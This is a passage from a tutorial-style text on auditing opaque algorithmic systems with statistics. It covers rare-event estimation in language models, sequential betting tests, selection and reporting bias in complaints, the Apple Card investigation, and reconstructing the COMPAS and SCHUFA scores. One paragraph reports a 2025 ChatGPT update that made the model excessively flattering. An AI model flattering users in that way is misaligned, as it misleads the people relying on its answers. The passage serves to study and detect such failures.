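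**Working towards rare events in stages.** Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, needed far fewer queries to estimate how often a model produces an absurdly long reply. They sent Claude Sonnet 4.6 1,000 prompts drawn at random and kept the 100 with the longest replies, all above 492 tokens (the word fragments in which models write). They then varied those prompts, keeping only variations that also passed 492 tokens, and again took the top tenth. After one more round the bar stood at 2,243 tokens, and 23.3% of the replies above it reached 6,000. The estimate is the product of the stages:

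0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.233 = 0.000233

This took 3,700 queries through an API. Sending 3,700 random prompts would have produced about one such reply, too few to estimate a rate.

The result applies only to the study's artificial prompts, which the researchers assembled from token patterns in a smaller model. Using a different small model changed some estimates a hundredfold. Eshra and colleagues warn that the figures do not estimate how often real users encounter the problem. They checked the method against plain sampling only for more common events on open models.

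Forecasting is another option. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimated the probability that each of 900 questions would draw out dangerous information, then extrapolated from the highest probabilities to the worst of 90,000 questions. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth in 86% of cases. Most of these experiments relied on the model's internal probabilities for its words, which chat apps do not display. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) measured probabilities near 1 in 10,000 with 500 samples, but this required altering the model. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) also used signals from inside the model. Companies could use these methods on their own systems, but outsiders lack the necessary access.

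### Searching many subgroups

An auditor with no particular suspicion may test the young, the old, phone users, people in each state and so on. If the policy treats everybody alike and the auditor runs 20 independent tests at 5% significance, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%.

The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of tests. With 20 tests, each must reach 0.25% significance. Distinguishing a rate of 20% from one of 30% then requires a sample of about 550 per group in every subgroup, up from 290. Holm's method is never less powerful than Bonferroni. It compares the smallest p-value with 5%/20, the next smallest with 5%/19, and so on until one fails.

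Corrections for multiple testing work only if the auditor counts every test, including those that found nothing. *Pre-registration*, publishing the plan before seeing the data, lets others check that every test was counted. *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* (2026), on whether a model has trained on its test questions, shows what such a plan can contain: power fixed at 80%, decision criteria stated in advance, a sample capped at the number of independent groups of questions, and Holm's method for the secondary analyses.

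A published plan also makes later changes visible. Williams and colleagues registered forecasts of how often GPT-5.4 would misbehave. After seeing the outcomes, they found two errors in the figures they were comparing against. One rate had been copied as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7. Correcting the errors weakened their results. For their comparison with forecasts based on difficult test prompts, the p-value (the probability of a result at least this strong by chance alone) rose from 0.006 to 0.047. They reported both versions and said the corrected result no longer counted as confirmation.

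An auditor who has no hypothesis can explore the data from half of the users, then test any patterns they find on the other half. The split must be by user, because two halves of one person's history are not independent.

### Checking results as they arrive

Volunteers rarely all report on the same day. Testing the data each week and stopping when the result becomes significantKeeps the risk of a false alarm above the nominal level. With ten evenly spaced checks at 5% significance, the risk rises to about 19%. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) points out that with unlimited checks, a false alarm is certain eventually.

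Sequential tests avoid this by treating the audit as a series of bets. The auditor starts with $1 and bets against the company's claim at odds that would be fair if the claim were true. The running total is an *e-value*, a quantity whose average is at most 1 if the claim is true. *Real-time Program Evaluation using Anytime-valid Rank Tests* (2025) explains that the auditor can reject the claim at 5% significance once the e-value reaches 1/0.05, or 20.

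Suppose the fictional lender claims that only 20% of customers get the higher rate, and the auditor suspects 30%. Each higher quote multiplies the total by 0.3/0.2 = 1.5, and each lower quote by 0.7/0.8 = 0.875. If the lender's claim is true, the average multiplier is 0.2 × 1.5 + 0.8 × 0.875 = 1, so the auditor has no expected gain. The chance of ever reaching $20 is then at most 5%, however often the auditor checks the total.

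This freedom reduces the test's power somewhat. If the true rate is 30%, the auditor needs roughly 160 quotes for an 80% chance of reaching $20, while a comparable test with a fixed sample needs about 110. But if the true rate is 50%, the bets reach $20 after about two dozen quotes on average, and the auditor can stop there. Sequential tests are therefore most useful when the size of the effect is hard to guess, or when reports such as complaints keep coming in.

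Zhou and colleagues extended the bets to searches of subgroups that aren't planned in advance. They test the claim that the system performs adequately in every subgroup that makes up at least 5% of inputs. At each step, the auditor may bet against whichever subgroup now looks weakest, without further correction. They tried this on software that extracts social information from clinical notes, whose accuracy ranged from 58% to 100% depending on the category. An automated auditor that did not know the categories learned to concentrate on the weak ones. In simulations with science questions, an auditor who already knew where the weakness lay could prove it with 15 to 25 observations.

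A system that passes such an audit may still have a weakness that the auditor lacked the skill to find. In the simulations, less skilful auditors often passed faulty systems. An auditor who seeks out difficult cases also cannot use them to estimate an average rate. Similarly, choosing queries near a system's decision boundary can speed up an audit but introduce selection bias (*Audit Me If You Can*, 2026).

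### Setting the sample size before collection

Take the consumer group that planned to test ChatGPT's loan recommendations with 200 volunteers in California and 200 in Germany.

1. Decide what to compare and what to count. The group will compare lower-income with higher-income volunteers in each country. Income history belongs to the user, so the group must count users.
2. Choose the smallest gap that would matter, and estimate the usual rate from a pilot. If 20% of higher-income users get an expensive recommendation and a rise to 30% would matter, each group needs 290 independent answers.
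3. Allow for the number of tests. With one test per country, each at 2.5% significance, the 290 become about 350.
4. Apply the design effect. If each volunteer asks on five days and the pilot shows a correlation of 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.3 = 2.2. Each group needs about 775 answers from 155 people, and the four groups need 620 people in total.
5. Check what the sample could miss. If none of the 155 people in a group meets a certain behaviour, it could still affect up to 2% of such users.
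6. Add recruits to cover losses. Only 193 of the 437 people who sent prices to the Instacart study supplied usable data. At that rate, the group must recruit about 1,400 people.
7. Write down when collection will stop and how the analysis will work, and publish the plan.

If the design is too complicated for the formulas, the auditor can simulate it by inventing users with realistic habits, running the planned test on them thousands of times, and counting how often it succeeds. *Monte Carlo Power Analysis for Small-System A/B Trials* (2026) did this for an experiment on newsletter readers, with 2,000 simulated trials for each set of conditions. The experiment needed 300 to 400 users per condition to detect a 1.5-fold increase in the odds of a response, and 750 to 800 to detect a 1.3-fold increase.

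With 400 volunteers and the same losses, the consumer group could reliably detect a gap of about 20 percentage points, but not 10. It could drop one country or ask each volunteer to state a randomly chosen income in the question. The second option needs far fewer people because each volunteer serves as their own comparison. But it would measure how ChatGPT responds to a stated income, which may differ from how it responds to an inferred one.

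## Correcting for who takes part and who complains

A larger sample reduces chance error but not selection bias. If dissatisfied customers are twice as likely to answer an auditor's appeal, recruiting ten times as many people the same way makes the estimate more precise but leaves it just as biased.

Users filter the data when they decide whether to join the audit, what to ask the system, and which results to report. All three filters affect complaint forms. Donated chat histories largely avoid the reporting filter, because they include dull conversations as well as alarming ones. In a synchronised test, where everyone makes the same request and sends in whatever appears, the main remaining filter is who joins.

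The third filter can create a difference where none exists. Suppose the fictional lender's chatbot misquotes a fee to 5% of customers in each of two groups of 10,000, harming 500 people in each group. The *reporting rate* is the share of affected people who report it. If the rate is 10% in the first group and 20% in the second, the auditor receives 50 reports from the first and 100 from the second, so the second group seems to be harmed twice as often. Different reporting rates can also hide a real gap. If the chatbot instead misquoted the fee to 10% of the first group, each group would send 100 reports.

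### How much reporting rates vary

Auditors rarely know the reporting rate, because there is usually no list of the people who were harmed. In *Whose Voice Do We Hear in the Marketplace?*, Raval (2018), an economist at the FTC, studied nine fraud cases where such a list existed because the authorities had obtained the company's customer database. Raval compared each list with the complaints about that company to calculate the number of complaints per victim.

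Complaint rates ranged from 0.35 per 1,000 victims, in a case where people typically lost $40 to $90, to 144 per 1,000, in a case where they lost about $2,800. An auditor can therefore infer very little about the number of victims from a count of complaints without knowing what kind of harm it was.

Reporting also varied between neighbourhoods. After allowing for income, education, age and several other factors, Raval estimated that complaints per victim were 61% lower in an area where all residents were Black than in one where none were. For Hispanic residents, the difference was 43%. Raval compared postal areas, so the estimates do not show which residents complained.

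The gap may exist because some victims did not realise they had lost money or did not know where to complain. But it was also large in cases with average losses of about $2,000 or more, which few people would overlook. Distrust of government does not explain the gap well either, since complaints to the Better Business Bureaus, which are private, showed a similar pattern. Raval favoured lower trust in society generally as the explanation, but the evidence for that is indirect.

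The pattern also depends on which organization people complain to. In *Which Communities Complain to Policymakers?*, Raval found that the US consumer finance regulator, the CFPB, received much higher rates of complaints from Black areas than the FTC or the Better Business Bureaus did. An auditor who applies a correction from one complaints system to another may therefore make the error worse.

### Quotas and weights

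An auditor can recruit by quota, deciding in advance how many people to take from each age group, sex or level of education. This works if the people who join resemble those in the same category who don't.

Quotas for the people invited do not guarantee a balanced group of donors. *Longitudinal Data Donation Behavior and Data Omission across Four Social Media Platforms* began with 2,318 German internet users, recruited with quotas for age, gender and education. Only 297 (12.8%) donated data in the first round. Willingness to donate also depends on attitudes that quotas rarely cover. Keusch, Pankowska and colleagues (2024), in *Do You Have Two Minutes to Talk about Your Data?*, found that people who trusted researchers were more likely to donate their Facebook data. Hase and Haim (2024), in *Can We Get Rid of Bias?*, tried to reduce the problem through survey design, without success.

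Weighting corrects the balance afterwards. Suppose 200 of the lender's customers send in quotes, and the auditor knows from published figures that 40% of all customers are under 35:

| | Under 35 | 35 and over |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all customers | 40% | 60% |
| Volunteers | 160 (80%) | 40 (20%) |
| Volunteers quoted the higher rate | 80 (50%) | 8 (20%) |
| Weight for each volunteer | 40/80 = 0.5 | 60/20 = 3 |

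Without weights, 88 of 200 volunteers, or 44%, got the higher rate. With weights, the estimate is

0.4 × 50% + 0.6 × 20% = 32%.

The correction makes the estimate somewhat less precise, because 40 people now account for 60% of the result. A common rule of thumb estimates the effective sample size by dividing the square of the summed weights by the sum of the squared weights. Here that gives 200²/400 = 100, so the 200 volunteers provide about as much precision as 100 equally weighted ones.

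The estimate of 32% is right only if, within each age group, getting the higher rate did not affect who volunteered. Suppose customers who got the higher rate were twice as likely to volunteer as others their age. Then only 33% of the young and 11% of the rest actually got the higher rate, or 20% overall. Weighting by age would have moved the estimate in the right direction but left it 12 points too high.

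Statisticians call data *missing at random* if the recorded facts fully explain who is missing, and *missing not at random* if they don't. *Digital trace data collection through data donation* (2020) recommends giving a questionnaire to everyone invited, including people who then refuse to donate. The answers give the auditor more facts to weight by and make it more plausible that the recorded facts explain who is missing, though the auditor cannot confirm this from the donated data alone.

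Raval corrected for the reporting filter by giving more weight to complaints from areas with a low predicted number of complaints per victim. The typical majority-Black area received about twice the weight of the typical area nationally. In 2015, nearly all-Black areas had 30% to 40% more fraud complaints per person than areas with no Black residents. After weighting, their estimated rate of fraud was about 3.5 times as high. Surveys that ask people directly about fraud also find much higher rates among minorities, which supports the direction of the correction. The exact size of the correction depends on whether the nine cases were typical of fraud in general.

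Selection also matters more for some questions than for others. *How Representative Are Data Donations?* (Bruns, 2026) summarises a conference talk by Ernesto de León, who invited about 4,600 people from a representative Dutch panel to donate data. The 500 who donated had more digital skills, more education and more trust in science. But the relationships between people's characteristics and online habits were often similar among donors and in the full panel, although some changed direction. An auditor with unrepresentative volunteers may therefore do better to ask whether income affects a quote than to estimate how many customers get the higher quote.

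### Comparing users with themselves

An auditor can reduce selection bias and the sample needed by having every volunteer request two quotes, one with a stated income of $25,000 and one with $45,000. The auditor must assume that nothing else relevant changed between the two requests. Extending the result to other customers also requires assuming that the system responds to them as it does to the volunteers.

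Donated histories allow similar comparisons for past events. Zhao and colleagues describe lining up each person's records around a dated event, such as a change of job. Complaints suit this less well because people's willingness to complain can also change. If a newspaper reports on hidden fees in May, a rise in complaints in June could come from the article rather than from a change in what the lender does.

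### Collecting everything

An auditor can avoid the reporting filter by collecting all of a user's interactions, whether or not the user thought them worth reporting. The auditor then assumes that the record is complete.

In the German study, donors could review their files and delete entries before sending them. Forty of the 297 first-round donors, or 13.5%, deleted something. They mainly removed comments, searches and contact lists, and nobody removed any TikTok viewing history. Those who deleted part of a Facebook file removed an average of about 80% of the entries in the affected category. Across both rounds, donors who deleted entries were on average about six years younger than those who didn't.

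That pattern is a concern for chatbot audits because a chat history is largely text the user wrote. Privacy may require auditors to let donors delete conversations, but auditors should at least record how many were deleted.

Even a complete history contains only the requests a person chose to make. If richer customers ask about mortgages and poorer ones about overdrafts, the chatbot will give the two groups different answers even if its policy ignores income. Having everyone ask the same questions removes this difference in requests, but the results no longer show how often customers encounter a problem in ordinary use.

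### Worst-case bounds

The auditor can calculate the result under the most extreme assumptions about the people who don't take part, instead of assuming that they resemble those who do. Suppose the auditor invites 1,000 randomly chosen customers and 600 reply, of whom 180 (30%) got the higher rate.

- If none of the other 400 got it, the rate among all 1,000 is 180/1,000 = 18%.
- If all of them did, it is (180 + 400)/1,000 = 58%.

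If the replies are accurate, the true rate among those invited must lie between 18% and 58%. The width of this range equals the share of invited people who did not reply, here 40 percentage points. At the German study's participation rate, the range would be 87 points wide and would rule out very little.

The range narrows under the moderate assumption that the missing customers' rate is between half and double that of the customers who replied. The missing customers' rate then lies between 15% and 60%, and the overall rate lies between 24% and 42%. Readers who find this assumption too generous can substitute their own.

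### Testing for unequal harm with reports alone

Complaint forms usually lack even a list of the people invited to respond. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) presents a test for this situation, which looks for groups that make up a larger share of the reports than of the people who use the system.

1. **Define the reference population.** This is everyone who could have suffered the harm, such as all loan applicants. The auditor must know what share of it each group makes up.
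2. **State the hypothesis.** For each group, the auditor presumes that its share of reports is no more than β times its share of the population, and looks for evidence against this. With β = 1.75, a group that makes up 10% of applicants would need to account for more than 17.5% of reports.
3. **Limit the differences in reporting.** The auditor assumes that no group files more than b times the average number of reports per harmful event. False reports count too.
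4. **Test as reports arrive.** The auditor updates the evidence for every group after each report and flags a group once the evidence is strong enough.

The third step turns a claim about reports into one about harm. A group's number of reports per person is its rate of harm multiplied by its reports per harmful event. Dividing by the same figures for the whole population gives

(share of reports) / (share of population) = (relative risk) × (relative reporting),

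where relative risk is the group's rate of harm divided by the average rate. If the left side is at least β and relative reporting is at most b, the relative risk must be at least β/b. With β = 1.75 and b = 1.25, the group suffers harm at least 1.75/1.25 = 1.4 times as often as average.

In the example with 50 and 100 reports, the second group makes up half of the customers but files two thirds of the reports, so it is over-represented by a factor of 1.33. Its reporting rate of 20% is also 1.33 times the average of 15%. If an auditor sets b to 1.33, the minimum relative risk is 1, which correctly indicates no evidence of unequal harm. With b set to 1.25, the auditor would wrongly conclude that the group's risk is at least 7% above average, and could not discover the error from the reports alone.

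For the fourth step, Dai and colleagues compared several sequential tests. The most useful was a version of the betting test, with a separate $1 stake for each group. Each new report multiplies a group's total by

1 + λ(x − βs),

where x is 1 if the report came from that group and 0 otherwise, s is the group's share of the population, and λ is the size of the bet, from 0 to 1. For a group with s = 10% and β = 2, a full bet multiplies the total by 1.8 when the report comes from the group and by 0.8 when it doesn't. Those odds are fair if the group sends exactly 20% of reports. The method adjusts λ using past reports.

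To account for testing many groups, the auditor flags a group only when its total reaches the number of groups divided by the accepted risk of a false alarm. With 29 groups and a 10% risk, the threshold is $290.

**Vaccine reports.** Dai and colleagues first applied the test to US reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after Covid-19 vaccination. They sorted people into 29 groups by age and sex, and assumed that false reports alone could not make any group more than twice as common among reports as in the vaccinated population. They ran the betting test on the reports in the order they arrived. It flagged men aged 18 to 29 after 61 reports, on 23 March 2021, and boys aged 12 to 17 after 241 reports, on 8 May. Later medical studies confirmed that young men had the highest risk.

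That result came quickly, but the researchers already knew which side effect to look for. The official figures also did not break down vaccinated people by age and sex together, so the researchers had to estimate the size of each group by multiplying the share of vaccinated people of that age by the share of that sex.

**Mortgage denials.** The second trial used 2019 applications to three large US lenders, with 115 groups defined by race, sex and age. The harm was a denial despite a healthy ratio of debt to income. No complaints database existed, so Dai and colleagues simulated complaints in three ways. In the first, the share of denied applicants who complained fell from 90% of those with healthy finances to 10% of those with the worst. In the second, every denied applicant complained. The third reversed the first, so most complaints came from people whose debts gave the lender a reason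 to refuse.

Each cell shows the average number of reports before the betting test flagged its first group, followed by that group's true relative risk:

| β | Mostly healthy applicants complain | Everyone denied complains | Mostly indebted applicants complain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 638 (1.70) | 519 (1.65) | 403 (1.65) |
| 1.4 | 1,542 (1.77) | 1,073 (1.72) | 718 (1.68) |
| 1.6 | 4,157 (1.82) | 2,714 (1.75) | 1,688 (1.71) |
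| 1.8 | 16,425 (1.98) | 9,977 (1.89) | 4,629 (1.76) |

On average, the first group flagged faced a risk at least 65% above average, even when most complaints were misleading. A faster test that is only approximately valid did worse in one case, with β = 1.6 and mostly indebted complainants. It stopped after 271 reports, and the groups it flagged had an average relative risk of 1.05, compared with 1.47 and 1.58 at the neighbouring values of β. The theory allows a result this low because one group in the β = 1.6 simulation filed 2.7 times the average number of reports per harmful event, so a flag guaranteed a relative risk of only 1.6/2.7, or about 0.6.

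The trial shows that the test can find groups with more denials, but it doesn't show the reasons for those denials. Applicants with healthy debt ratios can still differ in other ways that a lender may consider. The auditor also needs accurate population shares. US lenders must publish data on mortgage applicants, but chatbot companies have no similar duty. If a group makes up 12% of users and the auditor believes it is 10%, its over-representation will appear 20% larger than it is.

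The test also does not protect groups that rarely complain. Raval's weights suggest that victims in majority-Black areas are about half as likely to complain as victims in a typical area. If the same were true of a lender's customers, a group from such areas could be harmed at twice the usual rate and still send in its normal share of reports, so the test would not flag the group.

### The case for permanent reporting schemes

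Dai, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, argue that AI systems need permanent schemes for collecting such reports. People would report bad experiences with a specific system, and whoever ran the scheme would look for patterns and act on them. When Dai, Raji and colleagues wrote the first version, they knew of no widely used public scheme of this kind for AI. The machine learning conference ICML lists the 2026 version as *Mechanisms for Aggregated Individual Reporting Should be Established for Post-Deployment Evaluation*.

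Their main example is an April 2025 update that made ChatGPT excessively flattering. OpenAI had not spotted the problem in advance, but users complained on social media, and the company withdrew the update within about a week. The flaw affected many people and produced funny or shocking screenshots. A flaw that caused a chatbot to give bad advice to a few thousand people with a rare illness might never attract that attention.

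Complaints need to be analysed together as well as collected. The CFPB forwards each complaint to the company concerned and requires a reply, which may help the person who complained. Officials monitor the US vaccine database, by contrast, for side effects that appear unusually often. Dai, Raji and colleagues point to several side effects first discovered that way. They say they know of no enforcement or legislation prompted by the CFPB's database as a whole.

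They also discuss several objections:

- Reports may be too noisy or biased to use, and organised groups could flood a scheme with false ones.
- People may not know about the scheme or may find reporting too much trouble.
- A company that runs its own scheme can ignore or conceal the results.
- An independent scheme may run out of money. UberCheats, a browser extension for checking drivers' pay, no longer exists.

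They answer that careful design can reduce these problems and that only real schemes will show how serious the problems are. That is reasonable for discovering failures nobody thought to test for, since even a biased set of reports can reveal one. It is less convincing for measuring how common a failure is. For that, an auditor would do better to test what the reports suggest on people chosen without regard to whether they complained.

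### The Apple Card complaints

Apple and the bank Goldman Sachs launched a credit card in August 2019. On 7 November, a tech entrepreneur wrote on Twitter that the card had given him a credit limit 20 times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns. He blamed sex discrimination by an algorithm that customer service could not explain. A co-founder of Apple replied that he too had received far better terms than his wife. Within days, Goldman Sachs raised both women's limits to match their husbands'.

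The New York State Department of Financial Services' *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021) describes an analysis of nearly 400,000 applications from New Yorkers, made between the card's launch and the first complaints. The department used regression to compare applicants with equivalent credit characteristics and found that women and men had similar outcomes. It found no evidence of unlawful discrimination, either deliberate or resulting from an apparently neutral rule, but it criticised the companies' customer service and lack of transparency.

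The department also asked the bank to explain its decision for each person who had complained to the department of discrimination. In every case the bank could point to lawful factors such as credit score, income, debt or missed payments. Lenders assess each spouse's own credit history, though many couples believed that sharing their finances entitled them to equal limits. Sometimes only one spouse's name was on the mortgage, or one had several credit cards and the other had one. A wife and husband with the same house and bank account could therefore have quite different credit histories, which confounds a comparison of their limits.

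The people who complained were also strongly self-selected. Almost everyone who complained to the department had expected better terms because of past success in getting credit. The first tweets were about women with lower limits, so couples with the same experience had much more reason to post than couples with the opposite experience.

Suppose that, among the card's customers, 500 husbands had a limit at least ten times their wife's and 500 wives had a limit at least ten times their husband's. If 10% of the first group of couples and 1% of the second posted about it, Twitter would show 50 posts about disadvantaged wives and 5 about disadvantaged husbands. Wives would be the disadvantaged spouse in 91% of the posts but only half of the couples. These numbers are invented, but a policy that treats the sexes equally could produce a convincing collection of complaints in this way.

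The regulator's data avoided this filter because it included applicants who had no complaint. But comparing applicants with equivalent credit characteristics cannot detect unfairness in the characteristics themselves. Suppose women tend to have shorter credit histories because banks used to put mortgages in their husbands' names. A lender that rewards long histories will give women lower limits on average, and the gap will disappear once the analyst compares people with equally long histories. The regulator acknowledged that lawful credit scoring can perpetuate past discrimination in this way.

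The report gives no figure for the gap before or after adjustment, and no margin of error, so outsiders cannot tell how large a difference the analysis might have missed. It also doesn't explain how the department determined applicants' sex. If the department had to guess from first names and was wrong for 10% of women and 10% of men, a real gap would appear about 20% smaller in a sample with equal numbers of each. An average across all applicants could also hide worse treatment of a smaller group, such as married women with few accounts of their own.

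The analysis probably did not include the couple who started the controversy, because the entrepreneur said they lived in a community property state and New York is not one. In community property states, spouses generally own jointly what they earn during the marriage.

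## Reconstructing a scoring formula

The bank behind the Apple Card could tell the regulator which factors had determined each complainant's credit limit. An auditor without access to the scoring formula has to work it out from people's details and the scores they received.

### Fitting a surrogate model

Suppose the fictional lender gives every customer a credit score, and 1,000 customers donate their scores along with their age, income and other details. The auditor sets 200 customers aside and chooses a form for the surrogate model, such as a weighted sum:

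score ≈ a + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

Here each x is one of the customer's details and each b is its weight. Software finds the weights that bring the predicted scores for the other 800 customers as close as possible to the real ones. The auditor then uses the model to predict the scores of the 200. More flexible models, such as collections of decision trees, can fit curved relationships and effects that depend on combinations of inputs, but they are harder to interpret.

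Accurate predictions for the 200 do not prove that the auditor has found the lender's rule. The 200 come from the same pool of donors as the 800, so any accidental pattern in the donors' data will appear in both groups. A surrogate can also use one input as a stand-in for another that nobody recorded. If the lender rewards secure jobs and older customers tend to have them, a surrogate without job data will attribute the effect of job security to age.

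### Two formulas that fit equally well

If every donor opened a first bank account at 18, the length of each donor's credit history would equal their age minus 18.

| Donor | Age | Years of credit history | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 28 | 10 | 540 |
| Ben | 38 | 20 | 590 |
| Carla | 58 | 40 | 690 |

Two quite different formulas reproduce these scores exactly:

- 400 + 5 × age
- 490 + 5 × years of history

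So does 445 + 2.5 × age + 2.5 × years of history. To see why, write the formula as a + b × age + c × history and replace history with age − 18:

a + b × age + c × (age − 18) = (a − 18c) + (b + c) × age

The scores show that a − 18c = 400 and b + c = 5. Two equations cannot determine three unknowns, and more donors of the same kind would only supply the same two equations. Software may still report a single answer, either by dropping one of the inputs or by splitting the weight between them.

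The choice of formula matters for Dana, who is 48 and opened a first account two years ago after moving to the country. The age formula gives Dana a score of 640, and the history formula gives 500.

Behera and Payal (2026) state in *Post-Audit Mirage* that if two possible rules produce the same records, any method of analysis will reach the same conclusions with the same probabilities under both. They studied whether an offline check can tell a safe update to an AI agent from a harmful one, but the argument applies to any audit. Suppose the auditor answers "age" with probability p, "history" with probability q, and declines to answer with probability d. Since p + q = 1 − d, the larger of p and q is at least (1 − d)/2. The chance of a wrong answer is p if the lender uses history and q if it uses age, so an auditor who declines 20% of the time will be wrong at least 40% of the time under one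 of the two rules.

Real inputs usually move together only approximately. The auditor can then tell the two formulas apart in principle, but needs a larger sample. For a weighted sum of two inputs with correlation r, it takes 1/(1 − r²) times as many observations to estimate each weight as precisely as if the inputs were uncorrelated. That is about 10 times as many for a correlation of 0.95 and about 50 times as many for 0.99.

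### Changing one input at a time

If the lender offers an online calculator that accepts any details, an auditor can tell the age formula from the history formula with two queries. The auditor enters an age of 48 with 2 years of history, then the same age with 12 years. The age formula gives 640 both times, while the history formula gives 500 and then 550.

Even an auditor who can choose the queries must assume something about the form of the rule. Suppose a score has five inputs with ten possible values each. If each input adds points independently of the others, the auditor needs one starting query and nine more for each input, or 46 in total. If any combination of values could have its own score, the auditor needs to query all 100,000 combinations. A sensible approach is to make the 46 queries, then try some new combinations to check whether the points add up.

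Credit bureaus and courts score real people, however, and auditors usually have to work with whatever combinations those people happen to have.

### COMPAS and the effect of age

COMPAS is a commercial system that US courts use to estimate the risk that a defendant will commit another crime. Its maker, Northpointe, now called equivant, keeps the formula secret. Courts receive a general score and a violence score, each from 1 to 10, which the software derives from more detailed raw scores.

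The newsroom ProPublica used a public records request to obtain the COMPAS scores of all 18,610 people assessed in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014. Because these were official records, the sample did not depend on who volunteered. ProPublica then matched the scores to criminal records and used regression to estimate which factors raised a defendant's odds of a medium or high score, as described in *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (2016).

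In the model, after adjusting for age, sex, previous crimes and later reoffending, the odds of a medium or high general score were 1.61 times as high for Black defendants as for white ones. ProPublica reported that Black defendants were 45% more likely to get such a score and 77% more likely to get a medium or high violence score. The 45% applies to the model's baseline case, a man aged 25 to 45 who faced a felony charge, had no previous crimes and did not reoffend. His chance of a medium or high general score would be about 18% if he was white and 26% if he was Black.

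ProPublica's model divided age into three bands (under 25, 25 to 45, and over 45), so it treated an 18-year-old and a 24-year-old as the same age. Black defendants in the data were younger than white defendants, with a median age of 27 compared with 33. If scores fall with each year of age, Black defendants may have higher scores than white defendants in the same band partly because they are younger, and the model will attribute that difference to race.

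**How much age explains.** Stevenson and Slobogin (2018), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments and the Double-Edged Sword of Youth*, avoided this problem by giving every year of age its own variable, so the effect of age could follow any curve. They fitted models to the violence scores of 4,020 defendants:

| Information in the model | Share of the variation in violence scores explained |
|---|---|
| Age | 57% |
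| Criminal history and current charge | about 20% |
| Sex and race | 10% |
| Age and number of previous arrests | 68% |
| All of the above | 72% |

Age was less important for the general score, where it explained 27% of the variation.

The 57% measures how much of the difference between people's scores an auditor can predict from age, not how much of each person's score comes from age. Some of it may come from other inputs that change with age, such as employment, which Stevenson and Slobogin had no data on. When they removed age from the full model, the explained share fell by 48 percentage points, but part of that drop may also come from these missing inputs.

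Stevenson and Slobogin argued that the distinction hardly matters in practice, because young people get higher scores either way. That is a good answer to the question of who gets high scores, but not of what the formula contains.

**Isolating the age term.** Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020), in *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*, found a way to separate age from inputs they could not see. Northpointe's guide for practitioners describes the violence score as a weighted sum of age, age at first arrest, and three subscales: history of violence, education and work, and noncompliance, such as breaking the terms of probation. The method has three steps:

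1. Assume that each input adds its own amount to the score, and that the subscales can only raise it.
2. Look for people with no criminal history whose first arrest was at their current age. If their answers about work and education also add nothing, they have the lowest possible score for their age.
3. Plot everyone's score against age and trace the lower edge. The edge shows the contribution of age.

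According to the guide's formula, the edge should be a straight line. Instead it was a curve, which Rudin and colleagues approximated with straight segments fitted to about 100 people:

| Age | Fall in the raw violence score per year |
|---|---|
| Up to about 22 | 0.205 |
| 22 to 34 | 0.070 |
| 35 to 48 | 0.040 |
| Over 48 | 0.026 |

The estimated age term falls by about 0.92 between the ages of 18 and 24, a range within one of ProPublica's age bands. That drop is larger than the standard deviation of the score, which was 0.86 among the defendants Stevenson and Slobogin studied.

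The method works even if age is correlated with unrecorded inputs, as long as, for most ages, somebody has the lowest value on all of them. Rudin and colleagues could not check this for the education and work subscale because they had none of the 12 questionnaire answers it uses. If hardly any 19-year-old defendants have both finished school and found steady work, the lowest scores at 19 will include some points for education and work, and the estimated curve will be too steep at young ages.

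### What stayed unexplained

Rudin and colleagues subtracted the age term and tried to predict the rest of each score from criminal records. Adding age back as an input barely improved the predictions, which suggests that the curve had captured most of age's effect. Criminal history predicted surprisingly little of what was left, even though the guide lists it as part of both scores.

Missing questionnaire answers may account for much of the gap, and errors for some of it. One man with 22 arrests and 40 charges, including robbery with a deadly weapon, had the lowest possible violence score. Somebody may have entered his details into COMPAS incorrectly, or the researchers may have attached the wrong record to his score. ProPublica had checked 400 of its matches between scores and criminal records and found 3.75% were wrong.

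The researchers also tested whether race helped predict the remainder. Adding race reduced the prediction error by only 2% to 3% for both scores, with all four methods they used. They concluded that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race after accounting for age and criminal history, and that ProPublica's regression had not shown otherwise.

The criticism of ProPublica is sound, but the evidence for a weak dependence on race is less secure. Race is not in the guide's list of inputs, but answers about work, education or drug use could act as a substitute for it, and Rudin and colleagues did not have those answers. A model with race and one without it fitted almost equally well, so the fit does not show which one resembles the formula.

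A fully public method is also easy to misread. The 2018 preprint of *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction* (Rudin, Wang and Coker) said that ProPublica had assumed a straight-line effect of age. The published version corrected this to three age bands.

**The company's reply.** In its *Response to ProPublica*, equivant rejected the conclusion that its scores were racially biased. It also objected to claims that COMPAS uses 137 inputs to predict crime. Its *Official Response to Science Advances* explains that most of the 137 questionnaire items assess people's needs and do not affect the risk score.

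Two company representatives responded to the study of the age term. *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* (2020), a rejoinder by Rudin, Wang and Coker, quotes them as calling the guide's formula "clearly informal" and saying that transformations of the inputs were beyond its scope. Their response is the nearest thing to ground truth in this case. It fits the finding that age has a curved effect, but it doesn't confirm the numbers.

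The representatives also pointed out that COMPAS counts arrests, whereas the researchers had counted charges, and one arrest can lead to several charges. When Rudin and colleagues switched to arrests, a clearer lower edge appeared for criminal history. Some of what had looked mysterious in the formula therefore probably came from an error in their own data.

### OpenSCHUFA

In spring 2018, AlgorithmWatch and the Open Knowledge Foundation Germany started OpenSCHUFA, a crowdfunded campaign to reverse-engineer the scores of the German credit bureau SCHUFA. People uploaded their credit reports to a dedicated website. According to AlgorithmWatch's *SCHUFA, a black box* (2018), more than 3,000 people donated reports, and journalists from Spiegel Online and Bayerischer Rundfunk analysed about 2,000 of them.

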